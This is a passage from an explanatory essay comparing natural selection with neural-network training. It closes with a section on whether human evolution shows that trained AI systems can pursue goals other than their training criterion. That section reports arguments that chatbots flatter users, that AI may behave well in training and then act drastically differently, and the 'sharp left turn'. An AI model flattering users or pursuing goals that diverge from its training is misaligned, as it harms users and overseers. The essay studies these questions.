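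The optimisation account fits this experiment well, since the nearly constant environment and asexual reproduction help selection raise fitness. But the result applies only to fitness in one particular flask. After 20,000 generations, the populations had become better suited to their usual conditions but less able to cope with unusual ones. They grew faster than their ancestor at temperatures from 27 to 39°C, but tended to grow more slowly at 20°C and above 40°C.

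They also lost some abilities they never used. All 12 populations lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. In 2001, Vaughn Cooper and his colleagues found that mutants without the ribose genes were about 1 to 2 per cent fitter on glucose, and that cells lost the ability unusually often, at a rate of about 5 per 100,000 in each generation. At that rate, mutation alone would give each population about a 10 per cent chance of losing the ability in 2,000 generations. The chance that all 12 would lose it this way is less than one in a trillion, so selection must have helped.

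The cause of the other losses is more controversial. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski reported that the populations had lost the ability to use many other foods, mostly early on, when adaptation was fastest. They concluded that most of these losses were side effects of beneficial mutations, because mutations accumulating in unused genes should have caused losses at a steadier pace, and far more of them in populations with high mutation rates.

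In 2014, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx directly measured the growth of populations that had evolved for 50,000 generations, whereas the earlier study had used a test of respiration. They found far fewer losses, and even improvements on a variety of foods. The losses were significantly more common in populations that had evolved high mutation rates, so Leiby and Marx attributed most of the decay to mutations accumulating in genes that the bacteria no longer needed. Many of the populations with losses grew better on the affected foods at a lower temperature, as expected if the mutations had made enzymes less stable.

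How quickly unused genes decay depends heavily on the mutation rate. If harmless mutations disable an unused gene at a rate of one in 10 million per generation, only 0.5 per cent of such genes will be broken after 50,000 generations. If the rate is 100 times as high, 39 per cent will be. Actual rates differ from gene to gene, but Leiby and Marx's explanation predicts slow decay at normal mutation rates.

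The two explanations can therefore apply to different abilities. Selection removed the bacteria's ability to use ribose, while accumulated mutations probably account for most of the later losses. Either way, the bacteria lost unused abilities that might have helped them in other environments.

The experiment refutes the claim that evolution always makes organisms more independent. It does not fairly test whether changeable environments favour independence, because there is almost no change in the flasks for sensors or bet-hedging to deal with.

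However, one of the 12 populations became less dependent on glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present, and after about 31,000 generations this population evolved the ability to feed on it. Cells in all 12 populations also became larger. Size is one of Rosslenbroich's five elements of autonomy, so the bacteria gained autonomy by that criterion, though they lost some of their tolerance of different temperatures. Without agreed weights for the elements, nobody can say whether the bacteria became more autonomous overall.

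### When organisms become parts of other organisms

In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the name "major transitions" to a series of changes in how life is organised. In many of them, units that could once reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. These units include the bacteria that became mitochondria, the cells of animals, and worker ants, many of which cannot breed at all.

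Inclusive fitness helps explain why selection allows this. An animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry the same genes apart from new mutations. A skin cell that helps the body to reproduce passes on those genes as surely as it would by reproducing on its own. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that were unrelated to their host, but a mitochondrion can reach the next generation only if its host reproduces, so each still gains much from the other's success.

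McShea thinks the major transitions lack a consistent definition. The list includes human societies, for instance, although many animals formed more tightly integrated colonies long before humans existed. He counts levels of organisation instead, and finds that when a new level arises, its parts tend to become more different from each other and simpler inside.

To test the last point, he used published descriptions and electron micrographs to count the types of parts inside cells, leaving out a standard set that he assumed nearly all cells have. Single-celled eukaryotes averaged 5.5 other types, compared with 2.8 for animal cells and 2.4 for land plant cells. The closest single-celled relatives of animals averaged 4.6, and those of land plants, the green algae, averaged 3.9. The differences are statistically strong, though microscopists may not have reported every part.

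Specialisation allows a cell to lose parts. A single-celled organism has to feed, defend itself and reproduce, but a cell in a body can leave most of this to others. Human red blood cells have lost nearly all their internal structures, including the nucleus. The same seems to happen in ants and other social insects. Larger colonies with more types of worker tend to have smaller individuals, which are usually capable of fewer kinds of behaviour.

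McShea concludes that a transition moves autonomy from the parts to the whole. The body gains a stable internal environment and more ways to respond to the world, but its cells lose most of their ability to live anywhere else. He calls this loss "machinification", because the parts become simple, reliable and inflexible. Rosslenbroich had already noted that partners in a symbiosis may give up autonomy while the whole system gains it. To show what a colony can gain, he gives the example of honey bees, which keep their nest warm together.

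McShea suggests that selection generally favours simple parts because they are economical and because a part that is too independent is dangerous. A body needs cells that can divide, so it can never completely remove their independence, and some of them form cancers. But he admits that there is no positive evidence yet that selection for economy caused the loss of parts.

By his argument, any overall trend depends on whether biologists count organisms or cells. A human is much more autonomous than its single-celled ancestor, but the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body cannot survive alone, as that ancestor could.

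## How natural selection resembles gradient descent, and where it differs

People often compare natural selection to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The two follow the same equation under some narrow conditions, but many real populations do not meet them.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Training repeats four steps:

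1. The network produces outputs for a set of examples.
2. A formula compares these outputs with the right answers and gives a single number, the error or loss.
3. The computer calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. Together these slopes make up the gradient.
4. The computer changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

If θ stands for the parameters, *L* for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, the rule is

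$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

For example, a single parameter θ might start at 10, with a loss of (θ − 13)²/10 and a learning rate of 0.5. The slope at 10 is −0.6, so the parameter rises by 0.3 to 10.3. The slope there is −0.54, so the parameter then rises by 0.27. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 13, where the loss is lowest.

Calculating the slopes from all the data at every step would be slow, so developers usually calculate them from a small random sample, or mini-batch. This version is called stochastic gradient descent. Different samples give slightly different slopes, so the parameters jitter on their way down.

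### Lande's equation

In 1976 Russell Lande published an equation for how the average of a trait changes under selection. For one trait it is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\,\frac{d \ln \bar{W}}{d\bar{z}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average trait, *G* is its genetic variance and $\bar{W}$ is mean fitness. Suppose that beak length in a bird population averages 10 mm, with a variance of 1 mm², and that fitness follows a bell curve with its peak at 13 mm and a squared width of 4 mm². The logarithm of mean fitness is a constant minus ($\bar{z}$ − 13)²/10, which has a slope of 0.6 at 10 mm. If the genetic variance is 0.5 mm², the average beak grows by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 mm in one generation and by 0.27 mm in the next. Gradient descent took the same steps, with a learning rate equal to the genetic variance here.

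The equation follows from the covariance term of the Price equation. That term, the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. When the trait has a bell-shaped distribution, this slope is also the slope of log mean fitness. No organism calculates the slope; average beak length, for example, increases because birds with longer beaks leave more young.

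With several traits, *G* becomes a table of variances and covariances. If beak length and beak depth have a genetic covariance of 0.3 mm², selection on length alone also deepens the average beak by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 mm. Plain gradient descent would not change a parameter whose slope is zero. More elaborate training methods also multiply the slopes by a table, called a preconditioner, but engineers can choose its entries. *G* depends on the variation present in the population, which strong selection reduces and mutation later restores.

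This form of the equation also assumes that fitness does not depend on how common each type is. If it does, selection can lower mean fitness, as it did when defectors replaced cooperators.

### Training by mutation

Researchers have also studied the resemblance by training neural networks with mutations instead of calculated gradients. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), by Whitelam and colleagues, analyses a single network whose parameters receive small random changes. The training rule keeps every change that lowers the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by Δ*U* with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, so a larger β makes harmful changes less likely to be kept.

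An example with one parameter shows why this approximates gradient descent. Suppose the parameter mutates by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the parameter, and β is 1. The network accepts all downward mutations and 90.5 per cent of upward ones, so the parameter falls by an average of 0.0048 per mutation. If the loss is twice as steep, the average fall is 0.0091, or 1.9 times as much. With mutations of 0.01, doubling the slope multiplies the average fall by 1.99. The average movement becomes exactly proportional to the slope only in the limit where the mutation size approaches zero. Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations that the correspondence with gradient descent can also hold approximately for mutations of ordinary size.

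The result explains why mutation can train a network, but we can learn little from it about populations. There is only one network, nothing reproduces, and the acceptance rule comes from physics simulations of heat.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model described by John Gillespie and Allen Orr, in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries a number of random changes to a network and keeps the best. If the loss surface is smooth and has a slope, and the steps are very small, the best change comes to point along the gradient as the number of trials approaches infinity.

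Infinity matters here because, in a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues give the formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For 30 degrees, the chance is about 1 in 3,500 with ten parameters and about 1 in 10³¹ with a hundred.

Yet the algorithm worked when the team tried only 20 random changes at each step. It trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, reaching an accuracy of over 60 per cent after 800 steps, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. They propose that this works because a large network can improve in many different directions. Even gradient descent does not follow one path closely. When they calculated its steps from different samples of four images, the most common angle between two steps was about 80 degrees.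 The experiment shows that selecting random mutations can train a network of modest size, but not that the selected mutations follow the gradient.

### Frank's force, metric, bias and noise

Steven Frank, one of the theoreticians who treated Fisher's part of the change in fitness as the part due to selection, has proposed a single formula for selection and learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a set of traits or parameters as

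$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force **f** is the slope of performance. The metric **M** rescales it, so the same slope causes more movement in some directions than in others. The bias **b** covers directed changes that don't come from the current slope, and the noise ξ averages zero.

Frank derives the formula from the Price equation. The covariance term becomes **Mf**, by the same step that gives Lande's equation, the transmission term becomes **b**, and Frank then adds the noise. If the population narrows until its members are almost identical, the slope of the best-fitting line becomes an ordinary gradient, and the formula describes a single network.

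| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on traits | Variances and covariances of traits | Differences between parents and offspring | Genetic drift |
| Gradient descent | Slope of the loss | The same step size for every parameter | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Slope estimated from a sample | The same step size for every parameter | None | Choice of sample |
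| Newton's method | Slope of the loss | Longer steps where the surface curves less | None | None |
| Adam | Slope estimated from a sample | Shorter steps where recent slopes were large | Momentum from past slopes | Choice of sample |

Adam is a widely used training method that keeps running averages of past slopes and of their squares. The momentum in the table comes from the average of past slopes, which keeps parameters moving in a direction that has lowered the loss before.

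The law is a way of dividing up change, and Frank says it is not an empirical hypothesis. It applies equally well to a population that is getting worse. It makes the differences between methods easy to see, but fitting evolution and Adam into the same four columns does not show that a population could behave like Adam. This weakness is clearest in the noise column, because the law doesn't specify how much drift a population should have.

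### Grimmer's derivation

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer works in the opposite direction, starting with a population and asking which training methods could describe it. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes four main assumptions:

- Organisms reproduce asexually.
- The fitness of a genotype does not depend on which other genotypes are common.
- Mutations are blind, follow a bell curve and are equally large in every direction.
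- The group being tracked varies little compared with the distances over which the fitness landscape bends.

If mutation adds 0.01 to the variance of each trait every generation, one individual's descendants have a variance of 0.01 in each trait after one generation, 0.02 after two and 0.03 after three. Their average trait values move each generation by the current variance multiplied by the slope of log fitness, so the group moves toward higher fitness faster as its variance grows.

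Eventually the group varies too much for the equation to hold. A modeller can fix this by dividing it into narrower groups and following one at random. If the variance has grown from 0.05 to 0.06 and the modeller wants to return it to 0.05, the missing 0.01 does not vanish. It becomes the variance among the averages of the narrower groups, so picking one of them shifts the tracked average by a random amount with a variance of 0.01. If the modeller cuts the variance to 0.04 instead, the random shift has a variance of 0.02. In general, when the tracked variance σ² changes from one generation to the next, the variance of the shift is

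$$w_g^2 = \mu^2 - (\sigma_{g+1}^2 - \sigma_g^2)$$

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds. This is the amount of drift that Frank's law leaves open. Because the tracked variance is also the learning rate, lowering the learning rate adds noise. Raising it removes noise, but it can't rise by more than μ² in one generation, since the noise cannot be negative.

Stochastic gradient descent with noise of this size therefore simulates one lineage in an evolving population exactly or nearly exactly. Adding up many such lineages, each weighted by how much it has grown, recovers the whole population. Grimmer needs the first two assumptions here because sex would let lineages exchange genes, and frequency dependence would make the growth of one lineage change the fitness of the others. Either would make it impossible to follow the lineages separately.

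Adam does not pass this test, because of its momentum. If past slopes pointed east and the ground is now level, Adam keeps going east, whereas a population without selection can only drift. Grimmer's altered version stretches the tracked group along the direction of past movement. If the current slope still points partly east, the group climbs faster that way, but if there is no slope, momentum has no effect. He also scales the steps using only earlier slopes. Both the original and the altered Adam solved a standard test problem in which the best path follows a narrow, curving ridge.

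The derivation does not show that ordinary training is a form of evolution, because the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples and does not follow Grimmer's formula. The modeller also picks lineages with a shape that is useful for engineering, and Grimmer says there is no general reason to expect a population's variation to take that shape. His justification is that lineages that climb quickly contribute most to the later population. The test with the ridge had only two parameters, so it is weak evidence that altered Adam would train a large network well. The most serious limit for biology is that the derivation excludes sex and frequency dependence, which rules out most animals and nearly all social behaviour.

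### Flat minima and mutational robustness

A minimum is a setting of the parameters at which any small change raises the loss. In a sharp minimum a small change raises it a lot, and in a flat one it barely does. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs every parameter, the average loss near a minimum is approximately

$$L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(*H*) adds up the curvatures in all directions. Compare a sharp minimum with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100 to a flat one with a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Without noise, the sharp one is better. With noise of variance 0.01, the average loss is 0.5 in the sharp minimum and 0.105 in the flat one.

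Survival of the flattest works in the same way, with mutations in place of noise. Kucharavy and colleagues connect the two and suggest that a flat minimum, like a robust genotype, reflects redundancy. If several parts of a network detect the same feature of an image, damage to one does little harm.

Many researchers also expect flat minima to help networks generalise, or perform well on data they did not train on. New data give a slightly different loss surface. If its lowest point lies 0.1 away from the old one, the loss rises by 0.5 for a network in the sharp minimum and by 0.005 for a network in the flat one. Flatness resembles mutational robustness, while generalisation is closer to environmental robustness.

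There is substantial evidence for preferring flat minima. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) traces the idea to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997 and describes its empirical and theoretical basis as strong. In 2021 Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters instead of the loss at a single point. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), this method and its variants have consistently improved generalisation across many kinds of network and dataset. This is better evidence than a correlation between flatness and generalisation, because the method changes the training objective, but it may help for reasons other than flatness.

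The main objection concerns how to measure flatness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rewriting many networks can make a minimum as sharp as desired without changing any output. Take a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that multiplies every positive input by *ab*, and let the loss be (*ab* − 1)². The settings *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, *b* = 100 give identical outputs and a loss of zero. But the curvatures add up to 4 at the first setting and about 20,000 at the second, so raising *a* by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0001 and 1 respectively. Both networks must generalise equally well, so this kind of sharpness cannot determine how well a network generalises. A survey, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), accepted that flatness and generalisation are correlated but warned that different definitions of flatness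 can lead to very different conclusions.

Later researchers have mostly replied by changing how they measure flatness. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that curvature only has meaning once you specify how to measure distances between settings, and that a measure defined this way doesn't depend on how the parameters are written. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all settings connected by such rewriting as a single point before measuring curvature. In the example, this means looking only at the product *ab*, which is 1 in both networks. Miyagawa then proves limits on the error for new data, but only for squared errors and under further assumptions about the data.

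These replies answer the objection that flatness is arbitrary, but researchers still have to choose how to measure it. *Flatness After All?* adds that this choice can determine whether a sharp or a flat minimum is preferable for a given task. As with fitness, researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results.

Even when flatness is measured well, it may not be necessary for generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* reports artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly. Kucharavy and colleagues trained networks on eight of the ten digits and tested them on all ten. The networks in flatter minima performed better on corrupted images, but they did no better on the two unfamiliar digits and did not learn them faster. This supports their view of flatness as redundancy, but it is weaker evidence against the usual hypothesis,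 which concerns new images of familiar digits.

Biologists have less trouble with measurement, because mutations set the scale. A new way of writing down a genome does not change which mutations occur or how often. Noise in training can set a scale in a similar way. The two networks with *ab* = 1 give the same answers, but equal noise in each parameter would quickly push the second one out of its minimum. Flatness in the ordinary sense can therefore help predict where noisy training settles, though it can't by itself predict how well the result will generalise.

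### Mini-batches and generalists

Natural selection also resembles gradient descent when environments change. In Grimmer's model, if every generation faces a different environment, a lineage moves on average towards higher log fitness. Suppose each example in a dataset is one year's weather and the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness. The specialist with fitnesses of 3 and 0.3 then has an average loss of 0.05, and the generalist with 1.2 and 1.0 has an average loss of −0.09. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising geometric mean fitness, so it favours the generalist.

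This explanation fails if individuals face different conditions at the same time, but a model by Ferretti and colleagues shows how selection can still favour generalists in populations of modest size. Their example is the cells that make antibodies, which meet different foreign molecules in the same body. Each generation of their model has four steps:

1. Every individual draws one environment at random, which determines its fitness.
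2. A fixed number of offspring, *N*, replaces the population, and each individual's chance of being a given offspring's parent is proportional to its fitness.
3. The offspring inherit the genotype but not the environment.
4. Some offspring mutate.

The individuals in one environment act as a mini-batch, since selection tests them on one part of the conditions that the population faces. When fitness varies more between environments, luck has more influence on who reproduces. If $\bar{f}$ is the population's average fitness and $\bar{V}$ the average variance of a genotype's fitness across environments, drift acts as though the population had the size

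$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \bar{V}/\bar{f}^2}$$

With an average fitness of 1, a population of 128 drifts like one of 85 if the variance in fitness is 0.5, and like one of 116 if it is 0.1. When several genotypes have almost the same average fitness, selection hardly distinguishes them, and a population of genotypes with variable fitness drifts to other genotypes sooner than a population of reliable ones. Over time, a population therefore spends more time with reliable genotypes.

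The effect should shrink in proportion to 1/*N* as the population size *N* grows, so it should be negligible at about 100 individuals. But in the simulations, populations of 128 contained many more generalists than populations that evolved in the average of all the environments. The difference was greatest at intermediate sizes of around 100.

The populations also gathered on flatter parts of the landscape, where mutations changed average fitness less. This happened because, in that landscape, fitness also varied little between environments in the flat parts, so the simulation does not show that reliable genotypes generally sit on flatter ground. The effect on generalists also requires the genotypes with the highest average fitness to be less reliable, because otherwise ordinary selection would already favour the generalists.

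The comparison with training also depends on how developers sample the data. Ferretti and colleagues describe a classifier, a program that sorts inputs, that can use four features. One feature has a strength of 2 in all three datasets. The others have a strength of 5, but each appears in only one dataset. A classifier that relies equally on the strong features of two training datasets scores about 3.5 on both and 0 on the third. One that relies on the weak feature scores 2 on all three. Mini-batches push training towards the weak feature only if each batch comes from a single dataset. If developers mix the datasets before sampling, as they often do, each batch won't show how the datasets differ.

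### Differences between evolution and training

Developers write down the loss before training starts, and in ordinary training it stays the same, whereas fitness is not written down by anyone and can change as the population changes. Tall trees lower the fitness of their neighbours, but a network that improves at recognising digits does not make the digits harder to read. Some training is closer to evolution in this respect, for example when a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself.

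Training also needs fewer trials to find which changes would help. A computer calculates the slopes for all the parameters together by working backwards through the network, whereas testing each of a million parameters separately would take at least a million trials. In natural selection, a mutation is tested only through the survival and reproduction of the organisms that carry it. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a commenter replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) suggests that the bacterium *E. coli* looking for food is a closer biological match for gradient descent. It swims straight for longer when conditions are improving and tumbles into a new direction when they are not. However, it still samples the slope only along its path.

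A training run changes one network, while selection changes the proportions of different organisms in a population. In Grimmer's terms, a run corresponds to a single lineage. A population can keep two types indefinitely, as with the bacteria that make a protective enzyme and their neighbours that don't, and sexual organisms can combine useful genes from two parents, but a single network can do neither. A population also responds to the slope of its mean fitness, so its variety smooths out bumps in the fitness landscape that would stop a single point.

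An organism also has to stay alive to be selected. It has to get food and repair itself, and it dies if it fails. A network does not have to do any of this during training, because computers store its parameters and people supply the electricity. If it gives a wrong answer, the computer adjusts its parameters and continues training. Gradient descent itself does not reward a network for lasting longer or needing less help.

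The two processes also shape different things. CuriousApe11 argues that natural selection shapes the brain's structure and the rules by which it learns, while gradient descent is a learning rule applied to a structure that people chose. On this view, training is more like learning within one animal's life than like natural selection. The researcher Steven Byrnes largely agrees in his reply, but notes that another school of thought gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. This disagreement affects the dispute over what goals training produces.

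### What each account captures

The optimisation account describes gradient descent better than it describes evolution. Developers choose a loss function before training, and each step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero, provided the steps are small and use all the data. This holds slightly less well with mini-batches, because a step can lower the loss on one batch but raise the total loss. The account is less useful for explaining which of many parameter settings with equally low loss a network reaches, or how well it performs on new data.

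Mutational robustness helps determine which parameter settings training reaches, because noise drives parameters out of sharp minima sooner than out of flat ones. Environmental robustness corresponds to generalisation, but training favours it only to the extent that the data, and how developers sample them, show which features are reliable. Autonomy has no counterpart in this kind of training unless developers include a measure of it in the loss.

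Persistence is harder to match to a feature of gradient descent. By Arthur's measure, a network near a minimum is persistent because it changes slowly, but so is a network stuck on a plateau, where the loss is high and the slopes are close to zero.

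## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained AI systems

Researchers cannot tell from a training score what a capable AI system will try to do in situations it never met in training. Several AI safety researchers cite human evolution as an earlier case of inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than its training criterion. Natural selection produced human brains, but many people use them to avoid having children.

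### The argument from evolution

The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors with the highest inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. Contraception shows this, because people use it to have sex without having children.
3. So a process that selects for a criterion can produce minds that pursue something else.
4. Training also selects for a criterion, so a trained AI system may pursue something else.

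One clear case is enough to show that this may happen. Anyone arguing that it probably will, or that the result would be disastrous, would also have to show that training resembles human evolution in the relevant ways. People on both sides often treat these claims as the same.

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave the argument its standard form in 2019. They wrote about trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, and used human brains as their main natural example. Humans plan, unlike plants growing towards the light, and their goals can differ from the criterion by which evolution selected their ancestors.

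In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that when the descendants of apes became clever enough to reason about inclusive fitness, they did not start eating and mating for its sake. Like apes, they still ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will similarly extend to new situations, and suddenly, but that the good behaviour it showed in training will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

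Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains the mechanism with squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to breed in spring would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive many winters before any squirrel could have had a brain capable of this, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. Such urges can misfire. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

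Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work the same way, strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They suggest that chatbots flatter people because training rewarded it and left them with something like an urge to flatter, which can seriously harm a user on the edge of psychosis. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large once people could make Oreos and Doritos.

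### Whether humans had a target to miss

Selection does not reliably raise any one quantity, and the right measure of fitness changes with the environment and the kind of crowding. If evolution did optimise a single quantity, humans would be a case of failure, because they could pursue that quantity and mostly don't. The book's supplement is inconsistent about whether evolution has a single objective. Its main text describes passing on genes as a "single, unified objective", but a footnote describes natural selection as not particularly simple or unified.

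Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection targets. He imagines breeding 100 moths for pale wings, with one gene affecting their colour. Of these moths, 36 have two pale alleles, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark. He lets all the moths with two pale alleles breed, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. The pale allele rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, and each pale allele leaves about 38 per cent more copies than a dark one. These figures measure how strongly he favoured pale wings, but he was selecting for pale wings, not fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds determine which moths breed.

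What selection favours can also reverse. Soot from factories once gave dark moths the advantage in English cities, and pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Sotala also describes a cycle in bacteria, which starts when a strain that makes both a poison and its antidote kills its rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the poison is a waste, and once none of them make the poison, making the antidote is a waste too. When the bacteria have lost the antidote, the poison becomes useful again.

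On this view, selection gave humans many desires, including those for sex, children and status, and people still have them. Sotala adds that people could choose to have small families before contraception existed. Some foraging societies practise infanticide, and a newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them, while the other 78 per cent had children or wanted them. He concludes that evolution may even be weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would continue to do so.

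Sotala's breeder example makes evolution look more arbitrary than it is. A breeder chooses pale wings in advance, whereas in the wild a colour spreads only because of its effect on how many descendants the animals leave. Dark wings, warm fur and parental love all spread because of this effect, which Parker also used to predict how long dung flies would mate. But Sotala is right that selection could act only on what animals did in the conditions they faced, so it never directly favoured an abstract wish for fitness.

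One reply to Sotala accepts most of this but argues that the argument doesn't need a single objective, only abstract drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, that leave the choice of action to reasoning. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people with the same drives built laboratories, organised worldwide vaccination and eradicated smallpox. An AI with abstract drives might likewise behave well in training and then act drastically differently when it has new options.

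Sotala agrees that this can happen, but answers that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease. If an AI's drives carried over as human ones did, he says, we might be happy with the result. His answer depends on the drives being good to begin with. An AI that had learned to seek approval could extend that drive in a way that people would understand but not want.

The same commenter argues that shifting selection is not unique to evolution. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained partly by playing against versions of itself, so a tactic that won early in training could stop working once its opponents learned to counter it. Sotala replies that training still pushed AlphaGo towards winning throughout, whereas evolution never shaped brains around one explicit aim. This difference makes human evolution a poor guide to systems that train on one stable task.

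Another critic points to sperm banks. A few men have had hundreds of children by donating, and almost nobody else tries. A man who had 200 children instead of two would leave 100 times as many copies of his genes. Sotala answers that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. He and his critic agree on the facts but disagree about whether to call this a failure. An AI system will also meet situations that were missing from its training, and the choice of word doesn't help predict what it will do in them.

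The researcher Alex Turner makes a similar point about reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a grader scores a system's actions and the computer makes high-scoring actions more likely. In one of the simplest methods, the parameters θ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)$$

where *a* is the action that the system took, π(*a*) is the probability it gave to that action, *R* is the reward and η is the learning rate. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1. Reward therefore sets the strength of an update, much as fitness measures the strength of selection, and nothing in the formula requires the system to represent reward or want it.

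In a 2022 example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. If its task was to get cheese, it failed, but it was still repeating the behaviour that training had strengthened.

### What population and birth rates show

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, accepts that evolution has a criterion and argues that humans meet it, as measured by the number of copies of their genes. The United Nations put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, while the highest estimates for wild chimpanzees are about 300,000. Humans therefore outnumber their closest relatives by at least 27,000 to one.

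Cannell measures alignment by the success of the species because the feared result of AI is human extinction. Humans could have died out, for example if everyone had stopped having children, but they did not. He accepts that genes and minds are never perfectly aligned, but he thinks an AI at least as well aligned with us as our minds are with our genes would leave us far better off.

Selection, however, acts on differences in reproduction, not on total numbers. If everyone had twice as many surviving children, the population would grow faster, but no gene would gain on any other, so the covariance term in the Price equation would be zero. Farming and medicine account for most human population growth, and they increased the copies of nearly all human genes together. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that the human species has done well, but not that people do what selection favoured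 among their ancestors.

Cannell's standard for success is also very low. If only extinction counts as failure, a future in which AI systems kept a few thousand people alive in a reserve would count as a success, though most people who worry about AI would not consider it one.

The world's population is still growing, but birth rates have fallen. According to the United Nations, women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. More than half of all countries are below that level, and South Korea's figure was 0.75 in 2024. Many more children died young in the 1960s, so the number of children per woman who survive to adulthood has fallen less than the number born, but still a great deal. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3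 billion in the 2080s.

*A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's supplement, adds evidence that people don't try to maximise their offspring. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, but people with that goal would pay the banks. Most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs.

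Selection could eventually correct low birth rates. Suppose that 95 per cent of people have 1.5 children per woman and 5 per cent have 3, and that everyone partners within their own group and passes the tendency on perfectly. The ratio of the second group to the first doubles every generation, so the second group is the majority after five. The population falls to about 55 per cent of its original size after four generations and is above its original size by the eighth. Real tendencies to have children are much less heritable, and culture changes faster than this, so any correction would be slower and less certain. Low fertility can therefore be temporarily maladaptive, but an AI system with a similar failure might do irreversible damage before anyone retrained it.

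The robustness account offers Cannell another defence. Katja Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, whether by starting, surviving or making copies. By that standard, people who want to live and to see humanity continue are surprisingly well aligned with selection. But anything that still exists does well by that standard, and tapeworms, which don't want anything, have lasted nearly a thousand times as long as our species, which is only about 300,000 years old.

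| Standard | How humans do |
|---|---|
| Each person tries to maximise inclusive fitness | Almost nobody does |
| The species is numerous | About 8.2 billion people, although birth rates are falling |
| The lineage persists | About 300,000 years so far |
| People still have the desires that selection favoured | Mostly yes, though often with different results |

"Changed environment" describes human behaviour best. Old desires produced billions of people when food and medicine became plentiful, and the same desires now lead to fewer births because of contraception, schooling and city life. Neither change required much genetic evolution. If inclusive fitness is the standard, the species is still failing, but the changed environment explains how this came about, and the inner-misalignment argument predicts failures of this kind.

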